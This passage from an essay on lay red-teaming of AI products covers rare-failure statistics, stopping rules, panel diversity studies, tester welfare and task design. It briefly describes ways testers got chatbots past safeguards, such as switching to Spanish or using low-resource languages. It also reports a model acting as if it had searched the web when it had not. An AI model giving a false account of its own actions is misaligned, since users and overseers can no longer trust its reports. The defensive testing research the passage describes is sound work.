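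Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing each request once can miss rare failures. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of that 74% may be errors by the language model that judged the answers, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate cannot have been that high for every model.

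Their result on wording matters more to anyone running a lay panel. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for a rewording with much the same meaning. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, but users often reword questions. Twenty-five people asking in their own words will probably find more harmful answers than one person sending the same sentence 25 times.

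Angell and colleagues also measured such small chances with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected the count by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the chances of specific outputs, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities.

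In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Software graders counted the failures in these answers and, after release, in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they found disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 real responses and disallowed self-harm content in 3.7. If lay testers sent the same mix of messages as those users, they would need about 2,700 probes for a 95% chance of seeing an example of the sexual content, and about 81,000 for the self-harm content.

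The forecasts were decent but not reliable enough to replace monitoring after release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates generally agreed within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mostly to differences between their test setup and the live product. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, but the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

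Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real responses. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004% for a failure that never appeared. But they assumed only that their audit would detect a new kind of failure if it appeared at least ten times. That assumption, with an allowance for up to ten new kinds, raises the limit to about 0.003%, so the audit could miss a failure that occurs in one response in 50,000.

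Old conversations don't cover a new feature, and a company launching its first product has none. It can use public ones, but when Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Somebody still has to try the new feature, and lay testers can do that before it has any users.

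### When to stop

Testers will never find every failure, so a team needs another way to decide when to end a round of testing. It can use the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing, to predict how often further reports will reveal new kinds of failure. The estimate is the share of valid reports so far that are the only one of their kind. If 40 of 200 valid reports are, about 20% of further valid reports should reveal new kinds of failure.

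This is because 160 of the 200 reports are each already covered by the other 199, while 40 are not. Each of those 40 would have been new if it had arrived last. If testing continues in the same way, the next report is in the same position as a report that arrived last.

Ecologists use this kind of reasoning to judge how many species they have yet to see. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes its use with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to beta tests with human users. A team could decide in advance to end a round when the estimate falls below, say, 5%.

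Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas claim too much for the estimate when they present it as an upper bound on the share of users who will meet an undiscovered defect. Reports come only from people who met a failure, so the 20% is a share of failures, not of users. If the 200 reports came from 4,000 probes, new kinds of failure should turn up in about 40 of the next 4,000, or 1%. The estimate is also an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, with 25 reports, it was at or above the true value in 53% of runs, so a team should allow some margin above it.

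The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. The Bias-a-thon's 53 reproducible entries fell into eight kinds of bias, so at most seven entries could have been the only one of their kind, and the estimate could not have exceeded 13%. If each entry had counted as a separate kind, the estimate would have been 100%. The team therefore has to settle the categories before it looks at the estimate. It has to consider severity separately, because the estimate counts a misspelt name and a dangerous dose equally.

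### When probes are not independent

These calculations all assume that each probe or report is independent of the others, and testers often break that assumption. Suppose one tester posts a successful prompt in the group chat and others send in 100 copies. The team now has 300 reports, of which 40 are still the only one of their kind, so the estimate drops from 20% to 13% although nobody has tested anything new. If testers instead copied each of the 40 unique finds once, the estimate would drop to zero.

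Testers who look for the same easy-to-find failures, as some of the crowdworkers in Feffer and colleagues' review did, have a similar effect without copying anyone. Their reports repeat one another, so the estimate falls while the harder areas remain untested. The estimate correctly predicts that more testing of this sort will find little, but it doesn't predict what users will find.

Repeated probes from one person are not independent when the failure depends on who that person is. Suppose a failure occurs every time for people with a trait that 5% of the population has, and never for anyone else. Ten randomly chosen testers have a 40% chance of including such a person, whether each sends one probe or twenty. Two hundred testers sending one probe each are almost certain to include one.

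Removing duplicates before counting causes the opposite error, because every failure then appears only once and the estimate is always 100%. The team needs to keep the repeats that different testers found independently and discard the copies, which is much easier if testers cannot see each other's reports until the round ends. Comparing the finds of two panels that worked separately gives another estimate of what both missed. Whichever method the team uses, it should restart the count when engineers change the product, because clean probes on the old version do not show that the new one is safe.

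## Choosing the testers

A lay tester has to send a probe that makes the product fail and recognise the answer as a failure. Arguments for a varied panel often conflate the claim that varied testers provoke more failures, or different ones, with the claim that varied people judge the same output differently. The evidence for the second claim is much better, although most of the differences in judgement are small.

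### The STAR experiment

Weidinger and colleagues tested both claims in STAR, the Google DeepMind exercise whose conversation topics differed so much from users' complaints. In January 2024, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules, producing 8,360 dialogues, and 286 people judged the results. Many did both, and all 313 participants lived in the US and wrote in English. The researchers did not name the chatbot, but any model from January 2024 is several generations old by late 2026, so its failure rates are out of date. The differences between groups of people may still hold, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer model.

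For each dialogue, a program randomly filled in a template that told the attacker which rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be (low, medium or high) and what purpose to imitate, such as looking up facts. The attacker chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. These groups included white people and men, so the results do not concern minorities alone. The researchers planned for half of the attacks on each group to come from its own members.

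Two annotators then rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the dialogues in their fields. Members of the targeted group normally judged the dialogues about hate speech and stereotypes, but the researchers gave some of these to outsiders for comparison. When the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the dialogue and both sets of reasons, then added a third rating and explanation, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

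The table compares members of the targeted group with outsiders at both jobs. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if membership made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
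| Annotators who saw a breach of the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators who saw a breach of the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Annotators who saw a breach, both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

### Provoking failures

In-group attackers were not significantly more successful than outsiders. They did slightly better at getting the model to break any rule and slightly worse at getting it to break the one they had been assigned. A company that already knows which group and which rule it wants to test therefore has little reason to require attackers from that group.

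A varied panel could still find extra failures despite this result. STAR gave every attacker a target, which removed the advantage varied testers are most likely to have, that of thinking of different things to try. The entrant who found Twitter's bias against Arabic lettering thought of trying Arabic memes. Many people could have found the same fault if Twitter had told all its entrants to try them. A success rate also doesn't show whether two groups of attackers found different failures.

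To test the claim properly, researchers would give a varied panel and a uniform one the same open task, then count the distinct, valid failures each found. Until somebody does this, the case for varied attackers rests mostly on individual finds like the Arabic memes and on the Bias-a-thon interviews. I find it plausible, but a company can't use it to estimate how many extra failures to expect.

Testers' practice may matter more than whether they belong to the group being stereotyped. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people looked for biases about their own identities. They struggled at first, but their attacks became more sophisticated and more successful once they had produced a first harmful output. People who don't share those identities might improve just as quickly.

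STAR's random instructions were useful regardless of who carried them out. They spread the attacks fairly evenly over combinations of race and gender. This let Weidinger and colleagues see that the chatbot produced stereotypes more readily about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that the separate effects of race and gender, added together, did not fully explain. Attackers who choose their own targets may produce too few dialogues about some combinations to reveal such a pattern.

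### Judging outputs

When judging hate speech, in-group annotators saw a breach in 50% of cases and out-group annotators in 41%. For stereotypes, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Writers who cite STAR may report a larger overall gap, 45% against 30%, because the preprint gives the out-group rate as 30% in its text but 39% in its table. Even the 39% is odd, since a combined rate should not be lower than the rates for both of its parts, so the hate speech result is safer to quote.

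In-group annotators differed from outsiders in what they objected to, not only in how strict they were. They objected more often when a dialogue referred to their group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, and more willing to excuse an answer because it carried a disclaimer. A panel with both kinds of annotator would probably notice more than a panel with only one.

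One reason to be careful with the result is that only 17% of the dialogues in this comparison had annotators of both kinds, so insiders and outsiders mostly judged different dialogues. Weidinger and colleagues also told matched annotators that their experience made them best suited to judge, which may have made them more likely to object. There is also no answer key for whether something is hateful, so more objections do not necessarily mean better judgement. The researchers argue that the people a remark insults have the better claim to decide. That is reasonable for insults, but it does not settle whether an answer about medicine or history is true.

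A team should keep the same mix of annotators from one version of a product to the next. If insiders judged the first version and outsiders the second, the measured hate speech rate could fall from 50% to 41% without any change in the product.

Annotators in STAR often disagreed, scoring 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement came from vague rules, which left unclear, for example, whether a story that depicts racism "promotes" it. The arbitrators usually weighed both annotators' arguments instead of picking a side, and their explanations showed which words in a rule were causing trouble. The researchers judged this by reading a sample of the explanations. They did not compare arbitration with taking a third vote, so we can't tell whether it produces better verdicts.

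#### DICES and DIVE

Larger groups of raters show how much judgement varies outside hate speech. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part of the study, 123 US residents rated the same 350 conversations. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the three to five that most projects collect.

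In-house safety experts judged the same conversations and marked 30% of them unsafe when the majority of the crowd had passed them. The reverse happened in 4%, so a varied crowd is not always stricter. The experts had an advantage, since they wrote the guidelines that raters follow. Majority voting may also have hidden many objections, because a third of individual ratings were "unsafe" but a conversation passes if only a third of its raters object. A company that recruits varied people and then takes a majority vote may lose the differing views it recruited them to provide.

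*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them. The main results use 31,980 responses from 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

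Most differences between groups were small. When judging harm to themselves, women were more likely than men to give the higher score (probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference). The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. The age gap was statistically significant because there were so many responses, but it would be too small to justify paying for an extra tester.

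Some combinations of traits mattered more than any single trait. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for the youngest Black raters. Combinations of age and gender showed no significant effect.

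The researchers also simulated the small panels that companies normally use. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. They found 24 to 28 such images for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups, or about 6% of the 450 images that concerned bias. A company may care a lot about those images even though the groups agreed on most of the rest.

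DIVE's comparison with trained raters is less convincing. Rastogi and colleagues report that raters trained in safety policy missed many of the biased images that the varied raters considered harmful. But they chose the images partly because the trained raters disagreed about them, and favored those that only one or two out of five had called unsafe, so the trained raters were bound to look lenient. The researchers also had no demographic details for the trained raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

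People can partly anticipate harm to others. The gaps in DIVE narrowed when raters judged how others would react, to 0.52 between women and men and 0.53 between Black and White raters. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators also scored harm to others higher than harm to themselves, and the gap was larger among White annotators. One possible explanation given in the paper is that women and non-White annotators were more sensitive to the kinds of image that more often showed people like them. A team with few in-group annotators should therefore ask about both kinds of harm, since people who are not offended themselves may still recognise an insult to someone else.

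### What demographic labels explain

Group averages are a poor guide to how the next person a company recruits will rate safety. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed several datasets of safety ratings with statistical models. Adding raters' demographics to the models improved the fit in all but two datasets, but it reduced the variation between raters by only 5.25% on average. Two raters of the same age, gender and ethnicity would therefore differ in strictness almost as much as any two raters. Cultural background also helped to predict ratings.

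Even patterns that look reliable may not carry over to new recruits. *Who and What?* (2026) split the annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset of judgements about offensive language, into two halves and looked for effects that appeared in both. The only characteristic that had such an effect by itself was how much importance annotators gave to care as a moral value, which is not a demographic trait. Other effects, such as one for annotators from Egypt, appeared in only one half. A sample that matches the population's demographics can still give different results from the next sample.

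An annotator's background seems to matter more for some content than for the average item. About 40% of the effects that *Who and What?* found in both halves were combinations of a feature of the wording with a characteristic of the annotator. This fits STAR, where group membership made a difference for hate speech but not clearly for stereotypes. A team that looks only at average scores could conclude that background hardly matters and miss the few outputs where it matters a lot.

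*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which reanalysed DICES by group, also warns that a person belongs to several groups and that findings about those groups may contradict each other. A company cannot use these findings to determine what any individual will value.

### Recruiting for experience or by quota

Since labels such as age and ethnicity explain so little, a company should usually recruit testers for experience relevant to the product. For a chatbot that explains welfare benefits, it could ask applicants whether they have claimed a benefit in the past two years. For an image generator, it could recruit disabled people, including some who use wheelchairs and some who don't.

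Quotas still keep a company from accidentally leaving out a large part of its public, which easily happens when it recruits through its own contacts. They are also necessary for comparing groups, because each group needs enough people.

The cost rises quickly with each added trait. DIVE needed 23 to 25 recruits for each of its 30 groups, and at $22.50 a person, the 637 raters in the main results cost more than $14,000 before platform fees. Adding a yes-or-no trait, such as disability, would double the number of groups to 60. Most product teams would do better to fill most places by experience, compare the panel with the product's expected users, and then recruit to fill the gaps. If they already suspect trouble for a particular group, they can give it extra places, since more testers from that group are more likely to run into a rare failure.

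Testers need to come from each language and country where the product is used. STAR's all-American panel could not have shown how the chatbot behaved in Hindi or Nigerian English. Weidinger and colleagues warn that English-only testing can leave risks undetected for speakers of other languages, and cite earlier work that used languages with little training data to get past GPT-4's safeguards. Recruiting speakers who live near the office is cheaper but only partly solves the problem. A Spanish speaker in Los Angeles can tell whether a chatbot's Spanish is rude, but may not know that its advice about a clinic makes no sense in Bogotá. DICES drew 173 raters from India and the US for one of its two parts, so recruiting in more than one country is feasible, but two countries are few for a product used worldwide.

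### Groups that are hard to recruit

Even studies designed to recruit a demographically balanced group struggled to do so. STAR could not find enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Only about 4% of its participants gave their age as 55 or over, which would be a serious gap for a product aimed at pensioners. Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers in three age bands, but after removing careless raters they had 49 people in the youngest band and 27 in the oldest. Rastogi and colleagues limited DIVE to men and women because their recruitment platform could not supply enough people of other genders for every demographic combination.

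A company should start early, recruit more people than it needs and go beyond a single online platform. Quality checks alone removed 15% of the raters in DICES. Charities, places of worship and community groups can reach people who have never signed up for online work, though a group's organisers may introduce only the members they know best. If places remain empty, the company should state which groups are missing. Asking an AI model to play the missing people is a poor substitute. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to answer as each group, its ratings matched the group's only weakly.

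#### Teenagers

Adult panels leave out teenagers, who may use different slang and have different reasons for asking a question. The youngest age bands in STAR and DIVE began at 18, and NIST's public exercise admitted only adults. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that children took part at DEF CON in 2023, but their participation doesn't show what children find or how testing affects them.

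A company whose product attracts teenagers has good reason to include some as testers. It should take more care with them than with adults, getting agreement from both the teenager and a parent and asking an independent ethics reviewer to look at the plan. Everyday tasks, such as getting help with homework or asking about a quarrel with a friend, suit teenagers better than trying to provoke sexual or violent answers, which adults can do using prompts based on how teenagers write.

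#### People in distress

A successful test may hurt a tester who is in distress. A company should not discover that its chatbot gives harmful diet advice to people with eating disorders by testing it with someone who is currently ill. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teamers who instead play a user with a history of eating disorders. People who have recovered could help write these roles, with a clinician's advice, because an actor's idea of the illness may be far from what patients type. They may prefer to comment on finished transcripts rather than have an unpredictable conversation with the chatbot.

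Screening out people in crisis still leaves vulnerable people on a panel. In STAR, 33% of participants reported anxiety and 16% reported depression. Any protection a company offers should therefore cover every tester from the start.

### Pay, consent and protection

STAR paid people for their time, at or above the local living wage, so nobody had a reason to rush. DIVE paid a fixed $22.50 for a study that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Someone who needed a full hour earned only $22.50 an hour, so a fixed fee penalises careful people. Paying for each success encourages testers to repeat easy attacks. Hourly pay that also covers training and breaks avoids both problems, but the company then has to check for people who do very little.

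Companies also need to budget for judging the dialogues, because a company that pays only for attacks will have many dialogues that nobody has properly read. STAR used 1,614 hours for attacks and 1,622 for annotation.

Gillespie and colleagues note that companies often compensate outside experts with API credits, job opportunities or prestige, and that contract work through vendors, often overseas, gives people less protection. Their essay reports no new data, but it draws on well-documented problems in content moderation, where companies used similar contracts and were slow to address the psychological harm.

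Testers need to know what they are agreeing to see for their consent to mean much. Before they sign up, the company should describe the worst material they are likely to meet, explain what it will do with their conversations and tell them that they can stop and still be paid for the time they have worked. Demographic questions should be optional. DICES let raters choose "prefer not to answer", and STAR made its questionnaire voluntary, so it lacked details for about a tenth of its participants. Missing some of this data is a small loss compared with pressing people to disclose their religion or sexuality.

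Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and that companies may rely unfairly on employees from minorities to make up for a team that lacks diversity. If a manager asks the only Muslim in the office to look for anti-Muslim insults, that employee's participation is not really voluntary.

Red-teaming can be harder on people than ordinary moderation because they have to invent cruelty as well as read it. Gillespie and colleagues describe a risk of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants who attacked their own group became more distressed and more conscious of stigma, and their opinion of their group fell. Some described a pounding heartbeat, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

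Together with STAR's result, this gives a company a good reason not to assign people to attack their own group by default. Outsiders were about as successful when the target was known, so the company can leave the attacks to willing testers and ask members of the group to judge a limited number of outputs. Judging can also harm them, but it is easier to limit. Members who want to attack should still be able to, since they may think of attacks that nobody assigned.

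Some protections are easy to provide. DIVE showed raters the prompt first, then let them view or skip the image. STAR built in rest and ways to opt out. Organisers can also give warnings, let people choose their topics and check on their mood, although Gillespie and colleagues caution that such checks can turn into workplace surveillance. They also object to calling an event safe because nobody visited the on-call therapist, since people may stay away out of stigma or not know that help is available. Contact with other testers can also help, so a confidentiality agreement should not stop testers from discussing the work with each other or with a doctor.

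We know little about how well these measures work. They mostly come from content moderation and common sense, and Gillespie and colleagues found little research on the psychological effects of red teaming itself. The surest protection is to reduce the amount of disturbing material testers see. Many useful lay tests, such as asking people to bring their own questions about a tenancy, involve hardly any.

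### Whether a few recruits can speak for a group

Critics of this kind of recruitment object that a handful of people cannot represent a community. The evidence on ratings supports them, because members of the same group disagree a great deal and their average view can change from one sample to the next.

Typical panels are also very small. Suppose 60% of a group would find an answer offensive. If a company asks three randomly chosen members, there is a 35% chance that most of them will say it is fine. With 25 members, the chance is still 15%. Even in DIVE, which had 20 to 30 raters per image, the raters were spread over 30 groups, so a typical image had only about one rater for each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. Its data can show how young Black women rated the images overall, but not what they think of a particular image.

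The objection is much weaker when testers are looking for failures. A tester who shows that a preview cuts out Arabic text does not need to represent Arabic readers, because anyone can repeat the test and see the result. One person can show that a failure exists, though not how many people it would bother.

To judge whether an output is offensive, the company needs more people and should not turn their answers into a group verdict. STAR's practice of keeping every rating with its reasons is useful because the team can learn something from one annotator's strong argument that a vote would hide. The team can take that argument seriously without treating it as the whole group's view.

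Defenders of recruiting testers from a particular community can add that leaving its members out is often worse, because the company's staff still decide what offends them, with even less information. This is a fair reason not to abandon the effort, but it does not justify a company in claiming the community's approval after recruiting three people.

A related objection is that the arrangement exploits the people it claims to include. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become extractive. Fair pay answers part of this objection, but not the complaint that testers supply painful knowledge while the company alone decides whether to act on it. A company can go further by letting testers help write the rules that annotators apply, and by telling them afterwards what it changed and what it chose not to change. It can also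 report exactly whose views it collected, writing "Fourteen of our 25 Muslim testers objected to this answer" rather than "Muslims find this answer offensive", which its evidence would not support.

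## Writing the task and supporting the testers

A well-chosen panel can still find very little if its instructions are poor. Testers told to "break the chatbot" may type a few insults, get a few refusals and give up, while those given a detailed script will test only what its author had already thought of. Most choices about a test session involve this trade-off, because whatever helps testers get started also influences what they try.

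### Free exploration or assigned scenarios

In free exploration, testers choose what to try. This suits a team that wants to hear about situations it has not imagined, such as Twitter's Arabic memes. But without direction, testers cluster on a few easy themes. If nobody reports a problem with, say, medical questions, the team can't tell whether the product handles them well or nobody asked one.

An assigned scenario gives the tester a role or a situation. It directs the tester to a subject the team is worried about and provides the context needed to recognize some failures. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop where participants played users of a virtual therapist and of a history tutor. One participant, playing someone with depression, asked for the tallest buildings in New York City, and the chatbot listed them. The same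 list would be harmless in a conversation about architecture, so a tester without the role would have had nothing to report.

The workshop also found that when participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to appropriate boundaries began to offer explicit, unsolicited advice on infidelity. A scenario can easily leave out which language to use, and a team that writes all its scenarios for English speakers won't find this problem. Even STAR's randomly generated instructions covered only the rules and groups that the researchers had listed.

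The workshop had no group working without scenarios, and its participants were mostly professionals, so it doesn't show how much scenarios add for lay testers. A cautious team can let testers explore freely before giving them scenarios, because a scenario may influence what they try next.

### Comparison, examples and personal experience

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied several ways of supporting testers. They first watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. Ten of the 11 had never used such a tool. They also interviewed seven practitioners whose companies already had outsiders test their AI products. The researchers then built a website, WeAudit, and asked 45 students to use it. The students' study lasted three weeks, but they did their main testing in one 40-minute session, and the rest was an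 optional online discussion. Ten practitioners, three of them from the first interviews, reviewed the results.

#### Asking people to use their own lives

The pilot testers had more to say when they tried prompts about places they had lived, jobs they knew or their hobbies. But most drew on their own experience only after the researchers told them to. A company that recruits wheelchair users and only asks them to "test the image generator" may therefore get prompts that anybody could have written.

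Each example in WeAudit ended by asking testers to think of prompts that could cause similar harm to them or to people they cared about. One student said this reminded them to try things they could relate to, and marked six of their nine reports as relevant to their own identity. The study had no group without the reminder, so the evidence that it helped comes mainly from the pilot and comments like this one.

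The request needs careful wording because testers can find it distressing to attack their own group. Asking testers about their home, work or routines is usually enough, and it lets them decide whether to bring in their religion or ethnicity.

#### Showing outputs side by side

WeAudit let testers view the pictures from two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Students spent 83% of their testing time on the comparison page, and 74% of their 164 reports involved a comparison. A list of earlier prompts also helped, since several students noticed a problem only when they looked back.

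Comparison works because a tester who sees only one output has no standard to judge it by. For the same reason, comparison is best at revealing unequal treatment and may draw attention away from other harms. When students labelled the groups their reports concerned, 69% of the labels were race or gender. More than half of their labels for types of harm were "stereotyping social groups". The comparison page and the examples may both have contributed to this, and the study can't separate their effects.

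Chatbot testers can make the same kind of comparison by asking one question in two languages or on behalf of two different people. They should send each version several times before reporting a difference, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

#### Giving examples

Beginners need help getting started. The students took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, and some said they would not have known where to begin without examples. WeAudit had 50 examples from earlier expert audits and showed three at a time, each with an explanation of the harm. Once a student had reported on race, the site prioritized examples about other subjects.

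Deng and colleagues found that students who viewed more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. But those who viewed many examples often submitted direct variations on them. One saw a comparison of "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. The correlation may mean that copying is a quick way to produce reports, or that keen students both read and wrote more. In the pilot, two people looked at only the first few examples and based most of their prompts on them, and a practitioner had seen the same thing at work.

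A team can limit copying by letting testers explore before they see any examples, and by giving different testers different examples. It can also take its examples from an unrelated product, which shows testers what a finding looks like without giving them one to reuse. If the panel is large enough, the team can give examples to only half of it and compare how many distinct, valid problems each half finds.

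#### Naming the use

Some students struggled to say whom a picture would harm because they did not know where it would appear. The researchers found dozens of reports hard to interpret and suspect the lack of a concrete use was one reason. Even testers who are free to explore should therefore know who the product is for and what people will do with its answers.

### Time limits, group work and rewards

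A short session costs less per person, so a team can afford more testers, which helps when a failure depends on who the tester is. But a 15-minute session on WeAudit would have ended soon after the average student's first report. Time pressure can also push people towards failures that are easy to find, as it did in some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. A long session may tire testers and expose them to more unpleasant material. WeAudit's 40 minutes is a reasonable starting point for beginners, with some of that time kept for rereading earlier conversations, but this is a judgement because the researchers did not compare session lengths.

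People who work together can remind each other of problems. One practitioner ran focus groups of four to six users because one person's story often prompted another's. Discussion also suits people who don't enjoy testing. In WeAudit's online forum, 17 students left 62 comments. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had submitted only one or two reports, so a company that counted only reports would have considered them poor testers.

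Working together can also lead to copying. One student who used WeAudit said that reading other people's reports made them want to submit something similar, although 12 others, out of 45, said that seeing which topics had been covered nudged them towards neglected ones. Testers should therefore work alone until they have sent their reports, then discuss them as a group. The team can keep any problems found during the discussion but should mark them as such, because they would distort an estimate of how many problems remain.

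How testers are paid influences what they look for. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, so paying per report would have left much of their work unpaid. Many students who wrote few reports relative to the prompts they tried still produced some that practitioners singled out as uniquely valuable. One practitioner thought it unfair to pay only for reports but worried that people might pretend to explore. Another suggested a bonus for categories that nobody had covered. This could reduce clustering, but if the team chooses the categories, testers would earn no bonus for finding a harm missing from the list. It could also tempt them to exaggerate weak findings. It is safer to keep hourly pay and add a small bonus for each new kind of problem that the team confirms.

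### Testing with AI help

In the shopping study by Park and colleagues, 71 students on one university course tested a shopping assistant that the researchers had built for the study. Each student worked for 12 minutes with three AI tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the tools first. The first tool suggested messages to send. The second, the detector, read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, with a category and a severity for each. The third drafted the report. Most of the students had never done any red teaming, but 46 studied computer science, AI or software engineering, so they knew more about technology than most lay testers would.

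| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful probes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per tester | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Testers with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Strategies tried per tester | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Kinds of failure targeted per tester | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Probes that testers rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
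| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty testers had a higher success rate with help and six had a lower one. The other 35 found nothing in either round, but they were not necessarily bad at testing, because twelve minutes was too short to distinguish lack of skill from bad luck. The average tester sent only 3.5 probes without help and 4.4 with it. If everyone had had the same chance of success on each probe, about 30 of the 71 would still have found nothing.

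The suggestions widened each person's search, though partly because people sent 25% more probes. They did not widen the search of the group as a whole, because even without help the 71 students had between them tried every strategy and targeted every kind of failure on the researchers' lists. A company with a large panel therefore has less breadth to gain than the figures for individual testers suggest. The suggestions did lead more people to try the less popular strategies.

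Suggestions also anchored testers, meaning they kept to the directions the tool had proposed. In the survey afterwards, 24 testers said the tool had helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, but six described anchoring. One noticed that their own prompts had begun to follow the style of the suggested ones. Of the 71 testers, 33 used only suggestions, so in that round the company would have seen mostly a language model's examples of what a shopper might ask. A company that recruits people for their experience should let them run out of their own ideas before it offers suggestions.

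#### How the study counted successes

A probe counted as successful if the tester thought it was. A language model extracted each tester's conclusion from their notes and report, but did not judge the shopping assistant's answer. The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% could therefore mean that testers provoked more failures, or that they became more willing to call an answer a failure.

There is some sign of the second. Probes that testers wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time in the round without help and 12.9% of the time in the round with help. Park and colleagues say testers may have learned from the suggestions, which is plausible. But in the round with help, the detector also assessed every conversation and flagged nearly all of them. The researchers acknowledge the problem and recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which round they came from.

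The detector flagged 275 of the 310 probes (89%), but only 51 probes counted as successful. Even if all 51 were flagged, testers upheld fewer than one flag in five. Yet the testers' category matched the detector's on 96% of the flagged probes, and the severity matched on 81%. The paper does not explain why testers usually agreed with the detector about the type of failure but rarely agreed that a failure had occurred.

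The most likely explanation is that testers chose a category and severity for what they had attempted, whether or not it worked. In the round without AI help, they rated 35 probes as high or critical in severity but considered only 11 successful, so at least 24 of the severe ratings went to attempts they thought had failed. In the round with AI help, at least 82 severe ratings did. The detector also seems to have flagged too much, as several testers complained.

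The drafted reports make the gap harder to explain. The drafting tool received the detector's verdict, and testers submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged, so one would expect more of the reports to describe a failure. Until independent judges read the conversations, neither 275 nor 51 is a reliable count of the assistant's failures.

The 96% also doesn't show that the detector was accurate. Testers could change a label before they submitted it, but agreeing took no effort, and one admitted not thinking much about the reports when working with AI. The detector also ran on the same model as the shopping assistant, so it could have shared the assistant's blind spots. Still, a few testers said that it caught problems they would have overlooked. A team can keep this benefit by having testers record their own verdict and reasons before they see the detector's. Sixteen words written by a tester may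 be more useful than 52 from a drafting tool because they show what the tester noticed.

#### What practitioners asked for

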